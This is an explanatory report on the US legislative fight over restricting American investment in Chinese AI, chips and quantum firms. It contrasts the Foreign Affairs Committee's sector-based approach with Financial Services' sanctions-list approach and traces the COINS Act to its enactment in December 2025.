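# The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the limits on US investment in Chinese AI

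## How Congress came to restrict US investment in Chinese AI

Outbound investment is investment in companies or projects abroad by US persons, meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone else in the United States. US governments have generally favored leaving it open. But since December 2025, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, has restricted part of it. The act lets the Treasury Department ban American investments in Chinese firms that work on certain kinds of AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and a few other fields, or require investors to report them. No earlier act had set up a program of this kind, according to *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

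The law came late, largely because two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives disagreed about its design. Michael McCaul of Texas, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to restrict investment in whole technology sectors, so that the rules would cover every Chinese firm in those sectors, whether or not the government had named it (the sector approach). Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, who chaired the Financial Services Committee, wanted the government to sanction individual companies by name (the list approach). Andy Barr of Kentucky, a senior member of McHenry's committee, led the writing of the bill that would have done so.

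### The gap in existing law

Officials worried about the other help American investors give Chinese companies as well as the money. An American venture fund that takes a stake in a Chinese start-up may also advise its managers, introduce them to engineers, customers and other investors, and give the company credibility that helps it raise more money. The government calls these "intangible benefits". According to the Congressional Research Service, Treasury aimed its first rules at deals likely to provide both capital and such benefits. This helps explain why the rules exempt publicly traded shares, since someone who buys a few through a broker doesn't advise the company.

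John Cornyn of Texas, the leading Republican advocate of restrictions in the Senate, estimated in a floor speech, *China* (2024), that American investments in Chinese companies had a market value of more than $2.3 trillion at the end of 2020, including $221 billion in AI and $21 billion in semiconductors. In a second speech six days later, *Outbound Investment Transparency* (2024), he cited an analysis in which US investors accounted for 37 percent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI firms raised from 2015 to 2021. The fundraising figure is closer to a measure of the deals at issue, because the $2.3 trillion probably includes many shares bought on stock exchanges, which the measure Cornyn was urging would not have covered.

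Three existing tools covered parts of the problem. Export controls restrict the transfer of specified goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign buyers. Sanctions restrict dealings with people and companies that the government has named. Blocking sanctions, the strongest kind, freeze a named party's assets under US jurisdiction and bar nearly all dealings with it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that Treasury leads, screens foreign investment in American businesses. None of these stopped an American investor from giving money and advice, but no controlled technology, to a Chinese AI firm that was not under sanctions. Congress considered closing this gap in 2018, when it strengthened CFIUS, but lawmakers weakened or dropped the proposed language on outbound investment, partly under pressure from business, and reformed export controls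 instead.

### Why two committees had a claim

Foreign Affairs oversees export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law under which presidents impose most US sanctions. Financial Services oversees Treasury's work on CFIUS and the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Cold War law to which Congress later added investment screening. A bill on outbound investment could draw on either law, and the compromise of December 2024 drew on both. Somewhat oddly, each side's preferred approach relied on the law that the other side's committee oversees. The sanctions that McHenry's side favored rested on IEEPA, and the sector restrictions that McCaul favored went into the Defense Production Act, so neither chair could easily legislate without the other.

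The two committees also shared members, including Barr and the Democrats Gregory Meeks and Brad Sherman. French Hill of Arkansas, who succeeded McHenry as chair of Financial Services in 2025, sat on Foreign Affairs as well during the dispute.

### The Senate vote, the executive order and the rival bills

In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add an amendment by Cornyn to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law to which members often attach other measures. The amendment would have required American companies to notify the government before investing in Chinese semiconductor, AI, quantum and other high-tech firms, but it would not have banned any investments.

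President Biden went further on 9 August 2023 with Executive Order 14105. It declared China's progress in technologies with military, intelligence and surveillance uses an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the finding that IEEPA requires. It also directed Treasury to build a program covering semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Investors would have to report some deals and forgo others. They would also have to work out which rules applied to them, because Treasury would not review each transaction as CFIUS does. Treasury's regulations took effect on 2 January 2025. Because the program rested on an executive order, a later president could have withdrawn it, and supporters in Congress wanted a statute.

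By the end of 2023 the House had two competing bills. Barr's H.R. 760 would restrict investment in listed companies, while McCaul's H.R. 6349 would restrict it by sector. Foreign Affairs approved McCaul's bill unanimously on 29 November, but McHenry opposed the Senate's amendment and had enough influence to keep it out of the defense bill. Bloomberg's *House Speaker Johnson Drops China Investment Curbs From Defense Bill* (2023) described an open Republican split between McHenry and two colleagues, McCaul and Mike Gallagher, chair of the House select committee on China. Speaker Mike Johnson removed the language and told McHenry, McCaul, Gallagher, Barr and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to settle the matter in the first quarter of 2024. Barr expected the cryptocurrency bills that McHenry wanted in the defense bill to be dropped along with the investment text.

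The talks ran far past that deadline. By December 2024 Johnson and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, both supported a text, and its backers hoped to attach it to that year's NDAA. The defense bill that negotiators released on the weekend of 7 December did not include the text.

This time Republicans blamed a Democrat, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. Cornyn told the Senate on 10 December that Jeffries had blocked the provisions and that "one person is standing in the way". Semafor's *US Congress drops China investment curbs from defense bill* (2024) also reported that Jeffries had stopped them. Two days after that report, *Restrictions on US investment in China may find spot* (2024) said he objected to including them in a bill that also restricted health care for transgender people. Jeffries' office would say only that "everyone remains at the table" and that nothing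 was final until everything was. If the second report was right, Jeffries objected to the defense bill and not to the investment limits, which is consistent with what followed. Cornyn acknowledged in the same speech that Jeffries had returned to the talks, and a week later the text appeared in a funding bill that leaders of both parties had negotiated.

### The text of December 2024

The funding bill was a continuing resolution, a stopgap to keep the federal government running until 14 March 2025. Congressional leaders released it on the evening of 17 December. It ran to 1,547 pages and, Axios reported, included the COINS Act among several technology measures.

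The part on sectors survives in the bill's text, the *Further Continuing Appropriations and Disaster Relief Supplemental Appropriations Act* (2024). It applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and listed technologies in two groups, "prohibited" and "notifiable". The prohibited group covered Chinese firms that

- develop AI models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, models that rely on advanced chips above a threshold in US export controls, or models designed for the Chinese government or for military or mass-surveillance use;
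- make chip design software or chipmaking equipment, or produce logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below;
- develop quantum computers or certain quantum sensors and networks;
- build large supercomputers or parts for hypersonic systems.

The clause on advanced chips set no minimum model size, so it could have covered systems far below the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The notifiable group covered less advanced chips and some other AI, including models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a hundredth of the upper threshold. Publicly traded securities were exempt, as were stakes of up to $2 million held as a limited partner (a passive investor in a fund). Treasury could fine a violator up to $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater, and could force the sale of a prohibited investment.

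Sanctions were the other half of the compromise. A draft dated 16 December and filed under Barr's name, the *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2024* (2024), would have authorized the president to impose blocking sanctions on Chinese firms that knowingly engaged in significant operations in defense or surveillance technology. An AI laboratory without such operations would not have faced these sanctions, but the sector rules could still have applied to it.

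Both halves left much to the executive branch. The president "may" impose sanctions, and Treasury "may" ban investments in the prohibited technologies. But Treasury had to write rules within 450 days requiring investors to report any listed deal it had not banned. If an administration banned nothing and sanctioned nobody, the result would look much like the notification measure that the Senate passed in 2023.

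### Musk and the shorter bill

The bill lasted about a day. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and a close ally of President-elect Trump, attacked it in dozens of posts on X, which he owns, urging Congress to "Kill the Bill" and calling for the defeat of any member who voted for it. Trump and Vice President-elect JD Vance then demanded a "streamlined" bill with an increase in the debt ceiling, and Johnson withdrew the original, as Axios' *Tech measures in limbo after CR collapse* (2024) reports. After two more attempts, Congress passed a shorter bill without the investment text at the deadline on 20 December.

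That same day Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, accused Musk of having a private reason to oppose the bill. In *Letter from RM DeLauro to Congressional Leadership* (DeLauro, 2024), she wrote that he "may have sought" to remove the provision to protect his own wealth and the Chinese Communist Party. She noted that Tesla made about half of its cars at its Shanghai factory, earned nearly a quarter of its 2023 revenue in China, and had a $200 million battery plant under construction near the factory.

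According to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Musk replied on X that DeLauro "needs to be expelled from Congress!" Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The letter shows that Musk had large interests in China but offers no direct evidence that the investment text moved him. His stated complaints were about the bill's cost, its length and a pay raise for lawmakers, and he did not appear to mention investment in China, as The Hill's *Democrat accuses Musk of tanking spending bill over China restrictions* noted. It is also not obvious that the text would have hurt Tesla much. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the text would have screened battery production, among other activities, but neither batteries nor cars appear in the text's list of technologies. DeLauro had written only that supporters of investment limits had *advocated* adding large batteries,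 and the letter's footnote cites a different bill, H.R. 3136. The text was more likely to affect Tesla's self-driving software, since it covered some AI, but it also exempted many dealings between an American parent company and its Chinese subsidiary.

On 24 December Barr and John Moolenaar of Michigan, who had taken over the select committee on China from Gallagher, introduced the COINS Act as a separate bill, H.R. 10559. The House sent it to both Foreign Affairs and Financial Services. It died when that Congress ended ten days later, but it put Barr, who had written the sanctions bill, on record as a sponsor of the compromise.

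### From the March 2025 funding bill to enactment

McHenry left Congress in January 2025, and Hill became chair of Financial Services. At Foreign Affairs, Brian Mast of Florida succeeded McCaul, who stayed on as a member. The text's supporters did not use the next funding deadline, in March, to try to enact it. *Republican China Hawks Say the Next Government Funding Bill Won't Have China Policies*, published by NOTUS, quotes Moolenaar as saying that a bill without extra policy had a better chance of passing. A Republican aide said any addition might lose votes when the majority was very narrow.

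On 13 March, Cornyn introduced the FIGHT China Act in the Senate. Fortnam (2025) reported in *Cornyn offers House-crafted outbound investment bill with bipartisan support* that it was "identical in all but name" to the December text. Its twelve other sponsors included Schumer and the Senate Banking Committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, and senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren. Barr introduced a companion bill in the House.

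The Trump administration was in less of a hurry. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Trump Admin Continues to Study Outbound Investment Bill, Official Says* (2025), Trump told agencies in February to consider expanding the existing restrictions, and in May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked the Financial Services Committee for "a bit more time" so that this review could inform the legislation.

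Hill had shown little urgency either. His first hearing on China as chair, *Examining Policies to Counter China* (2025), had seventeen bills attached, none of them on outbound investment. In his opening statement, Hill accepted sanctions and export controls as tools but argued that the United States would prevail mainly through its own economic strength. By July the committee's mood had shifted somewhat. Warren Davidson of Ohio, who chaired its national security subcommittee, opened a hearing on *U.S. Policy on Investment Security* (2025) by calling for an outbound investment bill "with severe sanctions", which was closer to the list approach than to McCaul's.

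In September, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was holding up the measure in the Senate, according to a Senate aide cited in *China investment curbs hit roadblock in Congress* (Mueller, 2025). Cantwell did not respond to a request for comment. A week later, House Republicans were considering a defense bill without the measure. Davidson said this was because the administration thought the threat of a law was more useful in its negotiations with Beijing than a law itself. *House defers to Trump on curbing investments in China* (Mueller, 2025) reported that House Republicans might still add the measure to the final version of the bill.

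The Senate passed its defense bill in October with the FIGHT China Act attached. House Republicans then began work on their own draft, combining Barr's bill with comments from Treasury, to use in negotiations with the senators. Mueller (2025), in *House Republicans draft new China investment curbs*, quoted a participant who said that, in contrast to McHenry's time, "everyone's actually working together." That was a little optimistic, since some Republicans on Financial Services still had reservations in early December and technology companies, including Microsoft, had raised technical concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *IVF, China, and housing*. Barr said the committee had planned a hearing on the subject, but that autumn's government shutdown prevented it, so members never had a chance to offer amendments.

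Even so, the compromise defense bill that negotiators released on 7 December 2025 contained the restrictions, again under the COINS name. The House passed it on 10 December and the Senate on 17 December, by 77 votes to 20. Trump signed it on 18 December.

Several people helped pass the COINS Act and claimed credit for it. Barr carried the text in the House and Cornyn in the Senate, with Moolenaar and Johnson pressing for it among House Republicans. Mast supported it publicly and presented it as the work of his House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose release *Chairman Mast Applauds NDAA Passage with HFAC-led Amendments* (2025) lists it among the measures the committee had led. The release also credits Trump with the investment restrictions that the act wrote into law, although the program began with Biden's order. Hill's role is less clear. Neither *Barr FIGHT China Act Will Make Trump's America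 First Investment Policy Permanent* (2025), from Barr's office, nor *Select Committee Victories Pass the House In the NDAA* (2025), from Moolenaar's committee, names him among the colleagues it thanks. But McHenry had shown in 2023 that a determined chair of Financial Services could keep such restrictions out of a defense bill, and Hill did not keep them out in 2025.

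## The Foreign Affairs Committee's case for restricting whole sectors

McCaul introduced H.R. 6349, the *Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act*, on 9 November 2023 with Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs. The bill would have given Biden's three-month-old executive order a basis in statute and extended its coverage beyond China to Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would also have added hypersonics and high-performance computing to the order's three fields of semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

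### What the bill would have restricted

The bill named five sectors but would have banned investment in only some of their technologies and products. Within a year of enactment, the president would have had to publish a list of those that might pose a "particularly acute threat" to national security if one of the four countries developed or acquired them. Regulations would then have banned Americans from investing in them in those countries. The president would have published a second list of technologies that might pose a less acute threat, and investors would have had to report deals involving these within 14 days of completing them. The president would have reviewed both lists every year.

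The sector approach therefore also relied on lists, but of technologies instead of companies. The bill only named AI as a sector and did not define it, so the president would have decided which AI systems to cover. In May 2024, McCaul proposed nearly the same text for the annual defense bill in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36* (2024), again without defining AI.

The bill defined investment broadly. It counted buying a stake in a company, lending money in return for a say in its management, forming a joint venture, and opening a new subsidiary to do research or manufacturing in one of the sectors. It also covered much of the advice and many of the contacts that accompany American money, because it counted taking a seat on a Chinese company's board, even as an observer, and starting to provide the company with certain business services.

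There were also large exceptions. Americans could still have bought publicly traded shares, index funds and mutual funds, and made small passive investments through venture funds. The president could have exempted deals below a certain size. Transfers of money from an American parent company to its subsidiary in China were also exempt, so an American company might have been unable to open a new AI laboratory in Beijing but free to keep funding one it already had.

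This was milder than McCaul's description of the bill. In *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks Restricting Outbound U.S. Investment into Chinese Companies*, a statement from the committee's November meeting on the bill, he said Americans should stay out of these fields "whether it's one dollar or one billion dollars".

Anyone who made a banned investment, failed to report a deal or misstated the facts would have faced civil penalties under IEEPA. The president could have waived the rules for any deal in the national interest, but would have had to tell Congress within 48 hours. The bill authorized special hiring powers and $25 million a year for the first two years, but left the president to choose which agency would run the program.

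McCaul called the committee's vote on 29 November unanimous. It was a voice vote, according to ProPublica's *H.R.6349* (2023), so there is no record of how each member voted. Seven weeks later, Barr, Hill, Davidson and Bill Huizenga of Michigan, all Republicans on the committee, argued for sanctions instead. All four also sat on Financial Services.

### Why the committee distrusted company lists

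McCaul set out his case most fully at a hearing on 17 January 2024, *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024). He and Meeks had chosen the witnesses together. Matthew Pottinger had been Trump's deputy national security adviser, and Peter Harrell had worked on international economics in Biden's White House. Both supported the sector approach, so any challenge had to come from the members.

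Harrell illustrated the gap in existing law with a hypothetical American venture capitalist who could not ship an advanced chipmaking tool to China but could put $20 million into a Chinese start-up trying to build the same tool. McCaul and the witnesses gave several reasons why a list of banned companies would not close this gap.

**Companies can evade a list.** McCaul said that when the United States lists a Chinese company, its owners can simply rename it. Pottinger said Chinese firms often use shell companies and complex networks of subsidiaries. The main evidence came from export controls. The Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and Harrell said China responded by creating front companies to obtain the technology. In October 2022 the Biden administration therefore restricted sales of advanced semiconductor technology to China as a whole.

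This is good evidence that lists leave gaps, but weaker evidence that sector rules close them. Hill noted that Huawei and SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, had since developed an advanced 5G chip. Huawei began selling phones with that chip in 2023, after the wider controls took effect. Harrell himself said Chinese firms had responded to the controls by working harder on their own technology, which he took as a reason to restrict investment as well.

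**Any firm in a key sector may supply the military.** Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government directs civilian companies and universities to support its military. In written testimony, Pottinger (2024) also cited the Communist Party committees inside nominally private companies and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all organizations to help the intelligence services in secret. On this view, investors can't tell from a company's current customers whether its technology will reach the military. Harrell argued that restricting one or two companies doesn't help much either, because the government can turn to others in the same sector.

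Pottinger's best example was 4Paradigm, an AI company that had received money from Goldman Sachs and Sequoia Capital China. It had reportedly sold the Chinese military software to help battalion commanders make decisions. Some of his other examples were weaker. Both sides in Ukraine were using drones made by DJI, which also had American investors, but this shows only that civilian drones are useful in war. It does not show that Beijing had directed DJI to supply them. Biren, a chip designer, was already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that face special export restrictions, so the government had been able to identify it by name. Americans could still invest in Biren because the Entity List does not restrict investment.

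McCaul called the listing of companies "backwards looking", since officials must first learn what a company has done. Harrell gave the example of SenseTime, a Chinese company that makes facial recognition software and attracted American investment as early as 2017. He said the US government restricted exports to SenseTime only in 2019, when it understood that the company was taking part in surveillance in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. By then American investors had already helped the company grow.

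Brad Schneider, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether sanctions would catch an AI start-up that only venture capitalists had noticed. Pottinger said sanctions could easily miss it, because a company's importance can take years to become clear. Harrell said a sector rule would probably catch it. Even if the rule allowed the investment, he said, the investor might have to report it, so officials would learn the company existed.

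This seems to be the strongest part of the committee's case. It's easier to predict that facial recognition will be useful for surveillance than to predict which of many start-ups will sell it to the police in Xinjiang. A sector rule still requires foresight, since officials in 2017 would have had to include facial recognition among the restricted technologies. It's much less clear how much harm such a rule would have prevented. Harrell knew of no public estimate of the value of harmful investments, though he said the Biden administration had catalogued many in a confidential study. He believed that restrictions 10 or 15 years earlier would have left China's technology industry less developed, but acknowledged that this was hard to know. Financial Services members doubted that restrictions would have had this effect, partly because other investors could replace American money.

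Pottinger's evidence that Treasury doesn't like adding names was its list of companies linked to China's military or surveillance industries. Americans may not invest in these companies' publicly traded securities. He called the list the only active program that limited American investment in China. The Trump administration had put 44 companies on it, along with 1,108 subsidiaries. In 2021 the Biden administration moved control of the list from the Pentagon to Treasury and dropped more than 1,000 of the subsidiaries. By January 2024 the list had 68 companies, and Treasury had added none since December 2021. Pottinger said China surely had more than 68 companies working on military modernization and surveillance.

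The small number may reflect a lack of staff as much as a lack of will. Pottinger said Treasury's analysts were spread thin because they also had to deal with North Korea, Iran and Russia, and that China was making it harder to find out who owned its companies. He thought a sector rule would need fewer analysts because officials would not have to investigate every company before Americans stopped investing in it.

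McCaul's own evidence was Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. In March 2023 he and Meeks asked Biden to decide within 120 days whether to sanction it under the Global Magnitsky Act, a law against serious human rights abuses and corruption. In their letter, which the committee published in *McCaul, Meeks Require POTUS to Authorize Sanctions Against CCP Surveillance Company*, they noted that Commerce had already put Hikvision on the Entity List for its role in the repression of Uyghurs and that the Pentagon had identified it as a Chinese military company. McCaul told the hearing that Treasury nevertheless decided against sanctions. He said "the weakness of the sanction model" was that Treasury "will not sanction."

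McCaul was inconsistent about Treasury's reason. In his opening statement he said Treasury had decided not to act, but he later said it had written that sanctions "cannot be done", which could mean it thought it lacked legal grounds. Treasury did not respond to a request for comment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Treasury Declined Request to Sanction Hikvision, Lawmakers Say* (2024). Barr also found the letter troubling, but he wanted to make Treasury explain such decisions every year.

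The Hikvision case is also weak evidence about investment in particular. Hikvision was already on Treasury's list of 68, as Hill pointed out, so Americans could not invest in its publicly traded securities anyway. Treasury had declined to impose stronger sanctions. A sector law would not necessarily have avoided the problem of a reluctant Treasury. Biden had put Treasury in charge of his own program, and under H.R. 6349 a reluctant administration could have defined the restricted technologies narrowly or granted waivers. The bill did at least require the president to restrict investment in the technologies he identified, whereas sanctions laws often leave the decision to him.

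### Can investors tell what counts as AI?

A sector rule saves the government work, partly by requiring investors to find out whether a company's technology is restricted. McCaul argued that businesses would gain clarity. Pottinger agreed, and said some investment funds had told him they would obey limits if Congress made them clear. He said some wanted stricter limits so that less scrupulous competitors couldn't take the deals they turned down.

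But AI is much harder to define than a hypersonic missile. Hill told the hearing that he could think of nothing broader, and asked whether investors would need "an army of lawyers" to work out what the rules covered. Pottinger conceded that AI was "tricky" and "not clear-cut". When he mentioned ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, as a firm whose AI was already causing harm, Hill replied that naming the company would be better in that case than restricting investment in AI.

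Thomas Feddo made the objection in more detail two weeks later, before a Financial Services subcommittee. Feddo had run the CFIUS process at Treasury and had earlier spent seven years in its sanctions office. In his *Statement of the Honorable Thomas P. Feddo* (2024), he criticized Treasury's August 2023 draft approach to carrying out Biden's order. The draft defined AI so broadly that the term could cover almost any machine-based system whose outputs influence a real or virtual environment. Treasury proposed to narrow this by restricting AI that was "primarily" or "exclusively" for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Feddo thought establishing whether a system met that test could be a "Herculean task" for an investor.

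Suppose an American fund wants to invest in a Chinese start-up that sells image recognition software to shopping malls and a few police departments. To apply a "primarily" test, the fund would need to know how much the police use the software, what they use it for, and perhaps how that is likely to change. Pottinger testified that China had shut down or taken control of many of the research firms that foreigners relied on to investigate Chinese companies. He was arguing against asking Treasury to examine companies one at a time, but a private fund would face the same difficulty.

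Harrell had already replied to this at the January hearing. He acknowledged that defining AI had been one of the most complicated problems when he worked on Biden's order. He said regulators should concentrate on AI with clearly harmful uses, such as facial recognition for surveillance, and on the most powerful general models, because a country that has those can build the applications itself. The aim was not to stop a Chinese hotel from having a customer service chatbot. He added that officials would settle the details in regulations, as they had for semiconductors under export controls, and that businesses had learned to follow those rules.

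The comparison works best for powerful models, which regulators can define by the amount of computing used to train them, much as export controls can define advanced chips by their measured performance. Treasury has since done this in part. No such measurement shows whether a customer will use software for surveillance. Feddo also warned that even for chips, separate investment rules might not match the existing export controls, which would leave companies following two sets of definitions. Harrell's reply shows that officials could write a workable rule for some AI, but not that investors could easily comply with one that depends on how a Chinese company's customers use its products.

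### Sanctions as a supplement

McCaul accepted sanctions but maintained that a sanctions list alone would fail. In his opening statement he said sanctions had "an important role" but could not replace a law on outbound investment. Later in the hearing he told Barr, "I am not opposed to sanctions," and said a compromise might take the best of both approaches. When the House select committee on China reported that five American venture capital firms had invested at least $3 billion in companies tied to China's military and human rights abuses, he responded in *McCaul Supports China Select Committee Report on U.S. Companies* that sanctions "did not and cannot solve this problem."

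The witnesses also saw a place for both. Pottinger agreed that blocking sanctions were more powerful than a ban on investment, but thought they could be excessive. Harrell wanted the government to sanction companies involved in serious abuses and add more names to Treasury's investment blacklist. But he warned against imposing blocking sanctions on every large company with military ties. All of China's major mobile networks were on the Pentagon's list of such companies, he said, and sanctioning them would leave American businesses in China unable to use their phones.

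The witnesses disagreed about how far a sector law should go. Pottinger wanted Congress to add fields such as biotechnology and robotics, cover publicly traded companies, and apply the rules to investments that Americans had already made, none of which H.R. 6349 did. Harrell preferred to start with a few technologies, because officials and companies would need time to learn how to apply the rules, and Congress could add more later.

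Treasury's final rule of October 2024 was closer to Harrell's advice because it covered only the three fields in Biden's order. In Export Compliance Daily's *McCaul Welcomes Treasury's Final Rule on Outbound Investment*, a committee spokesperson said McCaul was "glad" that the administration was going ahead with the rule and was still "fully supportive" of Speaker Johnson's efforts to pass a law that year.

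## The Financial Services Committee's case for a sanctions list

Barr wanted sanctions to be the main tool. He introduced H.R. 760, the *Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2023* (2023), on 2 February 2023, six months before Biden's order and nine months before McCaul's bill. H.R. 760 relied on IEEPA, so the House sent it to Foreign Affairs as well as Financial Services. Financial Services approved an amended version by voice vote that September. Foreign Affairs took no recorded action on it, according to govinfo, the government's online record of bills. The bill's seven cosponsors included two Democrats, Brad Sherman and David Scott.

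### What H.R. 760 would have done

Barr's first version started from two existing lists: the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, and the annex to Executive Order 14032, the basis of Treasury's investment blacklist. It would have required the president to sanction the companies on both, but only if he decided that the evidence was good enough and that sanctions would help.

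The amended version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 760* (2023), relied more on what a company did. It would have required the president to impose blocking sanctions within 180 days on any foreign company that Treasury found to be knowingly engaged in "significant operations" in China's defense or surveillance technology sector. Treasury would have looked for such companies on the two lists and on three that Commerce keeps for export controls (the Entity List, the Military End User List and the Denied Persons List).

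The bill would also have required Treasury to determine at least once a year whether each company in the annex met the test, and to report the results to Congress. For companies on the other four lists, Treasury would have had to explain why sanctions might not apply, but the bill set no schedule for that report. Barr told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Treasury would have to provide an explanation every year. That was right for Hikvision, which was on Treasury's blacklist, but not clearly so for a company only on one of Commerce's lists.

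The bill encouraged Treasury to pay particular attention to eight fields, with AI first. But a company without significant defense or surveillance operations could not be sanctioned just for working on AI.

If a company met the test, Americans would have had to freeze any of its property they held and could not have invested in it, lent to it, traded its shares or sold it goods and services without a license. Feddo noted that under Treasury's "50 percent rule", the same sanctions would automatically have covered the company's subsidiaries and many of its joint ventures. The rule partly addresses McCaul's complaint about renamed companies and shell companies, but only where officials and banks can find out who owns them.

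The bill would have exempted food, medicine, humanitarian aid and intelligence work, and would not have let the president restrict imports of goods. He could have waived sanctions on a company for a year at a time if he explained to Congress why this was in the national interest. The power to impose sanctions would have expired after seven years at most.

Barr called the bill the "most severe set of financial restrictions" the House had ever considered. Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Advances China Sanctions Bill Seen as 'Most Severe' Ever Considered* (2023) named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies the bill could reach. However, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 760, Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2023* (2023) noted that the administration could already block such companies, and estimated that any additional sanctions would affect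 only a small number of people. These views are compatible because the sanctions were severe, but Treasury, which had been reluctant to name companies, would still have decided who met the test.

### McHenry's defense of open markets

McHenry's more basic objection to the sector approach was that open capital markets were an American strength and that restricting investment meant imitating Beijing. When Treasury issued its final rule in October 2024, he called Chinese leader Xi Jinping "the most well-known proponent of restricting American investment in China" in the House Financial Services Committee's *McHenry Statement on Treasury's Outbound Investment Final Rule* (2024).

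Hill gave a fuller version of the argument when he opened a House Financial Services Committee hearing in February 2025. He said the country that launches a technology first doesn't always win, because it also needs an economy that can turn the technology into products. He added that sanctions "did not build a $30 trillion economy", a remark that applies as much to Barr's preferred tool as to McCaul's.

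Other speakers described what the United States might lose by restricting investment. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing in July 2025, Roger Williams, a Texas Republican, said American investors take their standards abroad with them, and that Chinese and Saudi investors take their place when they leave. Brian Reissaus, formerly the senior career official for CFIUS, added that investors bring expertise and technology home. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who teaches international studies at Indiana University, thought the United States should restrict investment only in technologies where it leads, because Americans have more to learn in the others.

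The comparison with Xi is effective rhetoric but a weak argument. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official at the think tank Center for a New American Security, testified alongside Feddo in January 2024. In *Principles and Policy Options for Designing Better Investment Barriers* (Kilcrease, 2024), she wrote that the goal was to address specific transactions, not to impose broad capital controls. Sanctions also restrict investment, as well as almost all other dealings with a company. McHenry's position makes more sense as the view that Americans should be free to invest in any company until the government names it and gives its reasons. This spares investors from interpreting vague rules, but it also leaves them free to fund a dangerous start-up that officials haven't noticed.

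### Barr's questions to Pottinger

On 17 January 2024, when McCaul's witnesses appeared before the Foreign Affairs Committee, Barr made a different argument, that sanctions would hurt Chinese companies more than a sector rule would. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he first said that the two approaches were not necessarily incompatible and that members were working on "potentially marrying" them. But he disagreed that a sector rule was stronger, and he asked Pottinger what it would leave untouched.

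Barr asked Pottinger whether limits on US investment would stop Beijing from subsidizing a state-owned company, and Pottinger said not necessarily. Pottinger agreed that they would not reduce what a Chinese military or technology company earned by selling its products around the world. Asked whether they would stop investors from other countries, he replied, "No, not unless we build a coalition." Barr then asked Harrell whether Treasury's existing blacklist affected foreign investors. Harrell said it did not do so directly, though they could not use an American bank to make the investment.

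Barr next asked whether full blocking sanctions would have effects beyond the United States, "if Treasury actually did it". Pottinger said they would. Finally, Barr pointed to the exceptions in McCaul's bill, which would have let Americans keep buying a Chinese company's publicly traded shares. Blocking sanctions would have ended that trade. Pottinger accepted that sanctions hit a company from more angles, but said the difficulty was getting Treasury to apply them. He welcomed the idea of a yearly requirement.

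Barr showed that a ban on American investment is narrower than sanctions, but sanctions would not have closed all the gaps he identified. Beijing could still have subsidized a blocked company in yuan, and the company might still have sold some goods to Americans because H.R. 760 exempted imports of goods.

Barr's argument is strongest on foreign investors. Foreigners who give a sanctioned company financial or other support risk sanctions themselves, as Republican staff explained in the House Financial Services Committee's *Better Investment Barriers* (2024), a memo for the hearing where Feddo and Kilcrease testified. Barr overstated this when he said blocking sanctions would "apply" to people who were not US citizens. The first version of his bill said more cautiously that listing a company "deters" people in other countries from dealing with it, and the amended version said only that it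 "may further deter" them.

Hill offered some evidence that investment bans alone do little. He said Hikvision's revenue had risen by 30 percent since Treasury blacklisted it, and China Mobile's share price had risen by 67 percent since its own blacklisting. Harrell replied that the blacklist and the new limits had different purposes. The blacklist covered large companies with military ties, which might be able to raise money at home, while Biden's order was mainly about early-stage companies. Hill's figures are therefore a fair criticism of the blacklist but little evidence of whether losing American investors would hurt a start-up.

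### Are sanctions easier to obey?

Feddo argued largely on administrative grounds. Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), had long experience, regulations already in place and established links with other agencies. Banks and businesses already had systems for complying with its rules. A sector program would need new officials, definitions and compliance systems.

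He listed other advantages of sanctions. Violators would be liable even if they had not meant to break the rules, and could face penalties of twice the value of the deal. Americans who already held stakes in a sanctioned company would have a reason to sell them. Sanctions would also cover the consultants and advisers who sell Chinese companies much the same help that venture investors provide. This was a bigger advantage over Biden's order, which dealt with investors, than over McCaul's bill, which covered some business services.

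Barr said his bill would give investors "red light, green light" clarity, according to Ripon Advance's *Barr's Chinese sanctions bill passes one committee; one more to go*. Davidson thought McCaul's approach would put a burden on small companies similar to one he had faced as the owner of a small manufacturing business in western Ohio. He had to sign statements that his metal contained no minerals from African conflict zones, although he had no way to trace it. Harrell disagreed, arguing that a manufacturer may not know where the tin in its steel came from, but an American who invests in China presumably knows the investment is there and which sector the company is in.

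Harrell's answer works for a company that makes chips but less well for one whose software has many uses, because it is again hard to define what counts as AI. Checking a name against a list is easier, but the 50 percent rule means an investor may also need to find out who owns an unlisted company. Feddo himself cited the difficulty of investigating companies in China as an objection to sector rules.

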